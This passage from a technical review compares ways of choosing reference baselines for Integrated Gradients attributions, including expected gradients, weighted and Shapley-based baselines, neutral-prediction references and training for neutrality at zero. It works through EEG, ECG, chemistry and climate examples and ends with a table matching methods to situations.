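Such problems can occur even when a network is accurate. Higgs and colleagues computed reference attributions by replacing the network's gradients in the IG formula with the derivatives of the true equations. The network's forecasts were nearly perfect overall, but its attributions agreed least with these references on the wings, where the forecasts were best.

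*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses two baselines made from the input. Using a blurred copy of an image as the baseline gives more credit to fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. In an EEG, blurring over time would leave the slow waves of deep sleep in the baseline, so they would get little credit. The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the end of its range that is farther from its actual value. Every pixel then differs from the baseline, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the image, so it does not represent the absence of that information.

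### A resting heartbeat, aligned in time

An ECG has a more natural single reference, the resting trace, which Getnet and colleagues use in place of zeros. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and used the sitting ECG as the IG baseline. A network recognised the activity from the ECG with 98.5% accuracy.

The two recordings can start at different points in the heartbeat. If a spike in one lies opposite a flat stretch in the other, the difference is large for a reason unrelated to the activity. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting trace by $s$ samples, where

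$$s = \arg\max_{0 \le p < P}\left|\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} t_k\, b_{(k+p)\,\mathrm{mod}\,P}\right|$$

Here $t_k$ are the $N$ samples of the recording to be explained, $b$ is the resting trace and $P$ is the length of one resting heartbeat. The sum is largest when the peaks coincide. If the signals have negative values, taking the absolute value could select a shift where the traces match strongly but upside down, but it does no harm on signals scaled to between 0 and 1, like the inputs of this network.

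A single shift cannot correct for a different heart rate. At 60 beats per minute, the resting spikes come at 0, 1 and 2 seconds. At 90 beats per minute, a walking person's spikes come at 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2 seconds, so the middle two line up with flat parts of the baseline. Rescaling the resting beats in time to match the target's heart rate first would remove this mismatch.

The P and T waves scored highest, and the main spikes scored low throughout. Getnet and colleagues attribute this to exercise changing the spikes less than the smaller waves. Alignment would also lower the spikes' scores, because placing spike against spike makes $x_i - x'_i$ small. The paper has no numerical comparison with a zero baseline that could distinguish between the two explanations.

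This baseline represents a neutral state of the heart, but the network confidently classifies it as sitting. The scores therefore explain why the network chose "walking" rather than "sitting", which is a sensible question in this study. Most EEG has no regular beat to align, so the method applies to EEG only in special cases, such as responses time-locked to a stimulus.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients (EG) replaces the single baseline with many real inputs and averages the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced it. For background data $D$ the score of feature $i$ is

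$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - y_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(y + \alpha(x - y)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

This is the IG score averaged over all baselines $y$ in $D$. By completeness, the scores add up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the background data.

EG can be estimated without running a full IG calculation for every baseline. Each step draws one background recording and one position $\alpha$ on the path, computes a single gradient, and multiplies it by $x_i - y_i$. The estimate is the average of these products over $k$ steps. The 2019 paper used 200 steps for photographs, as it did for ordinary IG. It also showed that EG can give credit to black pixels, which IG with a black baseline cannot.

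The path also stays closer to the data. If the recording and the baseline each have average power 1 and are uncorrelated, the power at position $\alpha$ is $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$, which never falls below one half. On the path from a flat line, the power starts at 0. The points between two recordings are still artificial. Halfway between two ECGs, the signal contains both sets of heartbeats at half their height.

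EG still requires the user to choose a reference distribution, which leads *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* to ask, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" That choice can make the attribution question more precise. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a related attribution method, cites particle physics work by Bardhan and colleagues, who obtained more meaningful scores by averaging over background events than by using a zero baseline. Background events are the ordinary collisions from which a detector must distinguish the rare ones. The equivalent for a seizure detector would be to use only seizure-free recordings as references.

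### The same target as compensated IG

In an additive model, IG gives channel $i$ its term $h_i$ for the recording minus that term for the baseline, so averaging over the background data gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = h_i(x_i) - \bar h_i$$

This is the channel's Shapley value, which compensated IG also estimates. If both methods use the same background data, they therefore differ only in their errors and the amount of compute they need.

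The table uses the earlier example with 61 channels and ten reference recordings. The entries for EG are the number of gradient steps, and those for compensated IG are the number of gradient steps plus the number of network runs.

| Recordings to explain | Compensated IG | EG, 200 steps each | EG, 1,000 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 650,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 810,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
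| 10,000 | 2,610,000 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

With 1,000 steps, EG takes less compute for up to about 760 recordings. If a gradient step takes three times as much compute as a run, the limit falls to about 260.

EG can be very noisy with only 200 steps. In the additive power example, the correct score for channel 2 of recording A is −3. If the recordings are uncorrelated, a single EG step for this channel has a standard deviation of about 16, compared with 3 for a single Shapley difference. The standard error after 200 EG steps is 1.1. Most of this noise comes from drawing $\alpha$ at random, because the gradient changes a lot along the path. Spacing the values of $\alpha$ evenly and drawing only the background recordings at random reduces the standard error to 0.24 with 200 steps, or 0.11 with 1,000.

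With ten reference recordings, the offset in compensated IG had a standard error of 0.03. Every corrected recording shares this error, so averaging over recordings does not reduce it. The errors of EG are independent when each recording uses fresh draws, and at 1,000 steps they shrink to about 0.008 in an average over 200 recordings. In this example, EG would therefore be faster and more accurate for scalp maps that average many recordings, while compensated IG would be more accurate for a single patient.

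If the channels interact, the two methods no longer estimate the same quantities. EG compares each recording with the background separately, so it needs no constant offset. In the earlier interaction example, with the two powers as input features and one background recording, EG gives recording B its exact Shapley values, −1.6 and 6.7, whereas compensation with A's offset gave 0.75 and 4.35.

EG matches the Shapley values exactly only for that kind of interaction. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3), with (0, 0) and (1, 2) as equally likely background inputs, EG gives 7.83 to $x_1$ and 3.17 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 6.75 and 4.25. EG divides every interaction by IG's rule, whereas compensated IG uses IG's rule for the recording being explained and Shapley's rule for the reference recordings.

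EG also scores every time point against the same background. This is the main reason to use it in a temporal network, where the user can read exact channel scores from the final layer.

### Weighting the baselines

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object that EG treats all baselines as equally informative. Their method gives each baseline $x^{(k)}$ its own weight $w_k$ for each image:

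$$\mathrm{WG}_i(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x^{(k)}\big), \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{D_k}$$

$D_k$ is the number of pixels that must be masked, starting with those that score highest under IG from baseline $k$, before the network's score falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. If $D_k$ is 10 for one baseline and 30 for another, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A binary search finds $D_k$ with few extra runs, but it assumes that masking more pixels always lowers the score.

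Tran and colleagues compared the method against equal weights on seven image networks, using six baselines: a black image, a white one, two plain images based on the photograph's own colours, and two of random noise. In a deletion test, where lower is better, the method lowered the score by 19% to 36%. For ResNet101, it fell from 0.057 to 0.037. The method also improved a measure of overlap by 6% to 19%.

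The deletion result is weak evidence, because the weights already favour baselines that do well when important pixels are masked. The overlap result is more independent. But none of the six baselines is a real photograph, so the experiment does not show that weighting improves on EG with real background data.

Weighting also makes recordings harder to compare. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus the weighted average of its outputs for the baselines, and the weights change from one input to the next. Two patients' maps would therefore be based on different references, so a difference between the maps could come from the weights.

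### Baselines chosen to match Shapley values

*Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* (2023) proposes Shapley Integrated Gradients, a different method with the same goal as baseline compensation. It searches for a set of baselines that partly imitates the sets of present and absent features in the Shapley calculation.

For the function $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3), for example, IG gives $x_1$ all 12 units from the baseline (0, 3), where $x_2$ is already present, and gives $x_2$ all 12 from (2, 0). The average is 6 each, which is the Shapley value. The match is exact here because neither feature changes the output on its own. In general, a small set of baselines can only approximate the full Shapley calculation.

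The paper reports that the method approximates the proportions of the Shapley values in GridWorld, a simple simulated environment, and gives more consistent explanations than other baselines on image tasks, with little extra computation. The paper has no results for recorded signals. For an EEG with few channels, the faster Shapley estimators described earlier are a more direct way to get Shapley values, since their error is easier to measure.

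### References with a neutral output

Hentschel starts from the question of why the network gives this output instead of its average output, $f_0 = \mathbb{E}[F(X)]$. For any reference distribution $Q$, which may be a single baseline, completeness makes the scores add up to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q[F]$. The question requires them to add up to $F(x) - f_0$, so the total error is

$$\big(F(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q[F]\big) - \big(F(x) - f_0\big) = f_0 - \mathbb{E}_Q[F]$$

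The size of the total error therefore equals the gap between the reference's output and the neutral output, and it is the same for every recording. Suppose the logit difference for "seizure" averages −4 and a flat line gets −1. With a zero baseline, the sum of each recording's scores is then 3 too low.

Both EG over all the data and baseline compensation remove this gap, apart from sampling error. Hentschel's objection to using all the data is that the average output may come from references far above it and others far below it. The neutral-prediction method instead averages IG over inputs that are each close to neutral:

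$$\mathrm{IG}^{N}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, Y)\,\big|\,F(Y) = f_0\big] \approx \frac{\sum_b K_h\big(F(y^{(b)}) - f_0\big)\,\mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, y^{(b)}\big)}{\sum_b K_h\big(F(y^{(b)}) - f_0\big)}$$

The function $K_h$ gives high weight to inputs whose outputs are near $f_0$ and low weight to the rest, and $h$ sets how near they must be. In the equal-weight version, the user picks a fixed number of inputs with outputs closest to $f_0$, then shifts the selected range up or down until the average output of the inputs in it is as close to $f_0$ as possible. The selection is not random, so repeating the analysis gives the same result.

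With several classes, Hentschel first subtracts the average logit from each logit and then looks for inputs that are close to neutral for all classes. If all classes share these references, a feature's scores for the different classes add up to 0, so a feature that is evidence for one class is also evidence against others.

EG over all the data and the neutral-prediction method use references with the same average output, so a recording's scores have the same total under both, but the methods can divide that total differently among the features. In an additive model, for instance, switching methods changes each channel's score by a fixed amount that is the same for every recording, and these amounts add up to 0 across channels. When the top scores are close, a small change can alter which channel ranks first, so a report that names only the most important channel should also mention any close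 runners-up.

The neutral-prediction method needs enough inputs with a neutral output. Suppose a confident classifier has two equally common classes and gives logit differences near −6 or +6. The average is 0, but hardly any recordings have an output near 0, and those that do may be full of artefacts or hard to classify for some other reason. They would be real recordings and neutral for the network, but poor representatives of normal EEG. Hentschel recommends reporting how many references the method kept and their average output. For EEG, looking at the recordings would also help.

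### Training the network to be neutral at zero

One can train the network to give a neutral output for a zero input, instead of searching for an input that already produces one. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) did this for networks that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. The baseline was a molecule with all its features set to zero.

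Each training batch had 99 examples:

- 33 real molecules
- 33 copies of the zero molecule with the label 1, "binds"
- 33 copies of the zero molecule with the label 0, "does not bind"

The copies are identical inputs, so the network must give them all the same probability $p$. Its average loss on them is $-\tfrac12\ln p - \tfrac12\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. McCloskey and colleagues report that the trained networks did predict 0.5 for the zero molecule.

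The resulting attributions were good enough to expose faults in the networks. McCloskey and colleagues labelled the molecules by known rules, such as "contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl". One network separated the classes for that rule almost perfectly, but some of its IG scores were on the wrong atoms. Guided by these scores, the researchers changed a molecule slightly so that it still satisfied the rule, and the prediction fell from 0.97 to 0.20. This confirmed that the network was using something other than the rule, as the scores had suggested. The study did not include networks trained without the zero molecules for comparison, so it is unclear how much the neutral baseline contributed.

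The recipe assumes that 0.5 is the right neutral value. If only 5% of recordings contain a seizure and the user wants to compare against the average prediction, 5% of the flat lines should be labeled "seizure". The network will then learn to give a flat line a seizure probability of 0.05.

Neutral training does not remove the other faults of a zero baseline. Stretches of signal at zero still score zero, and channel terms of +5 and −5 can still cancel in a neutral total. The network may also learn to treat the flat line as a special case, so that its output changes abruptly once the signal has a little amplitude. Most of the attribution would then come from this narrow part of the path, which a plot of $F(\alpha X)$ against $\alpha$ would reveal. Retraining also produces a different detector, so it does not help a hospital that wants to explain one already in use.

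### The dispute over a correct baseline

Some researchers think there is one correct baseline, or at least one correct way to find it. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks the best one for each input.

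Morasso and colleagues want the sign of a score to have a clear meaning. Their example is a network that distinguishes healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by the volume of the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in the disease. If a larger volume always raises the network's output for "healthy", a zero baseline gives everyone a positive score, because every volume is above zero. With a baseline on the boundary between the two classes, a volume below the baseline's gets a negative score. They tested the algorithm only on synthetic data.

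In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about images. They compare a baseline to the stationary ground against which we measure a car's speed. They argue that the natural baseline for an image is black, because pixel values start from zero. A black image does not produce a neutral output, but they accept its output as the output baseline. In their view, it is almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input.

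The argument for a black baseline depends on how the pixels are coded, and in standardised EEG, zero is not the absence of a signal. The claim about working backwards is also too strong, because Hentschel's method only has to select existing inputs by their outputs, which takes one run of the network per input.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, also proposes a single baseline, one meant to be as uninformative as possible. Tan objects that "missingness", the idea that a baseline represents absent features, has no quantitative measure.

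Others hold that the baseline states the question, so there are as many correct baselines as there are sensible questions. Higgs and colleagues support this view with an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues from 2023. A network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, and IG explained its estimate for 2022 with three baselines:

| Baseline | Question | Result |
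|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | Why 15.4°C instead of 0°C? | High scores across the tropics and subtropics |
| The average of 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | High scores for land and mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler than 2025 by 0.3°C? | Low scores everywhere |

All three baselines are physically reasonable, and none of the maps is a faulty version of another.

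Hentschel takes a position between the two, holding that the question being asked should determine the reference but that the comparison with the average output is "canonical". If a user has a decision threshold in mind, the same method works with that threshold in place of $f_0$.

The view that choosing a baseline means choosing which question to ask is more convincing, partly because the proposals for a correct baseline contradict one another. A detector of rare seizures might have its decision boundary at a logit difference of 0 and an average difference of −4. For a recording with a difference of 1, the attributions then have to explain 1 unit relative to the boundary or 5 relative to the average. Both totals are correct, and a clinician could reasonably want the first to understand why the alarm went off or the second to understand what makes the recording unusual.

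Even once the question is fixed, a reference can be a poor choice because its output differs from the intended one or because the path from it runs through signals that the network was never trained on. Hentschel criticizes an earlier method that solves for a single artificial point on the decision boundary, because such a point can lie far from the data. The points that Morasso and colleagues sample could also lie far from the data.

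### Choosing a reference

The table starts from what the user wants to know and has available. Its costs assume 61 channels and 200 IG steps.

| Situation | Method | Cost | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is additive, and channel scores are enough | Read the channel terms from the final layer | One run per recording, plus one per background recording | Whether the background data are suitable |
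| Channels interact, offsets are nearly constant, and there are many recordings | Baseline compensation | 610,000 runs once, then 200 steps per recording | Errors on held-out recordings, by class |
| Offsets vary, or the user needs scores for time points | Expected gradients | About 1,000 steps per recording | Whether new background draws change the result |
| The user wants Shapley's division of interactions for a few recordings | Shapley sampling | 61,000 runs per recording | The standard error of each channel |
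| Why does the output differ from its average, judged against neutral recordings? | Neutral-prediction references | 200 steps for each reference, for every recording | The number of references and how normal they look |
| Why did the network choose this class and not the other? | References near the decision boundary | The same, plus the search for references | Whether they resemble real recordings |
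| What has changed since the patient was at rest? | An aligned resting ECG | 200 steps per recording | Differences in heart rate |
| Zero is a meaningful state, and retraining is possible | Training for neutrality at zero | A new training run, then 200 steps per recording | Abrupt changes near zero, and each channel's own term |
| The model is nearly linear | The mean input | 200 steps per recording | The output at the mean against the mean output |
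| There are several plausible baselines for a photograph | Weighted baselines | 200 steps per baseline, plus the masking runs | Whether equal weights give a similar map |
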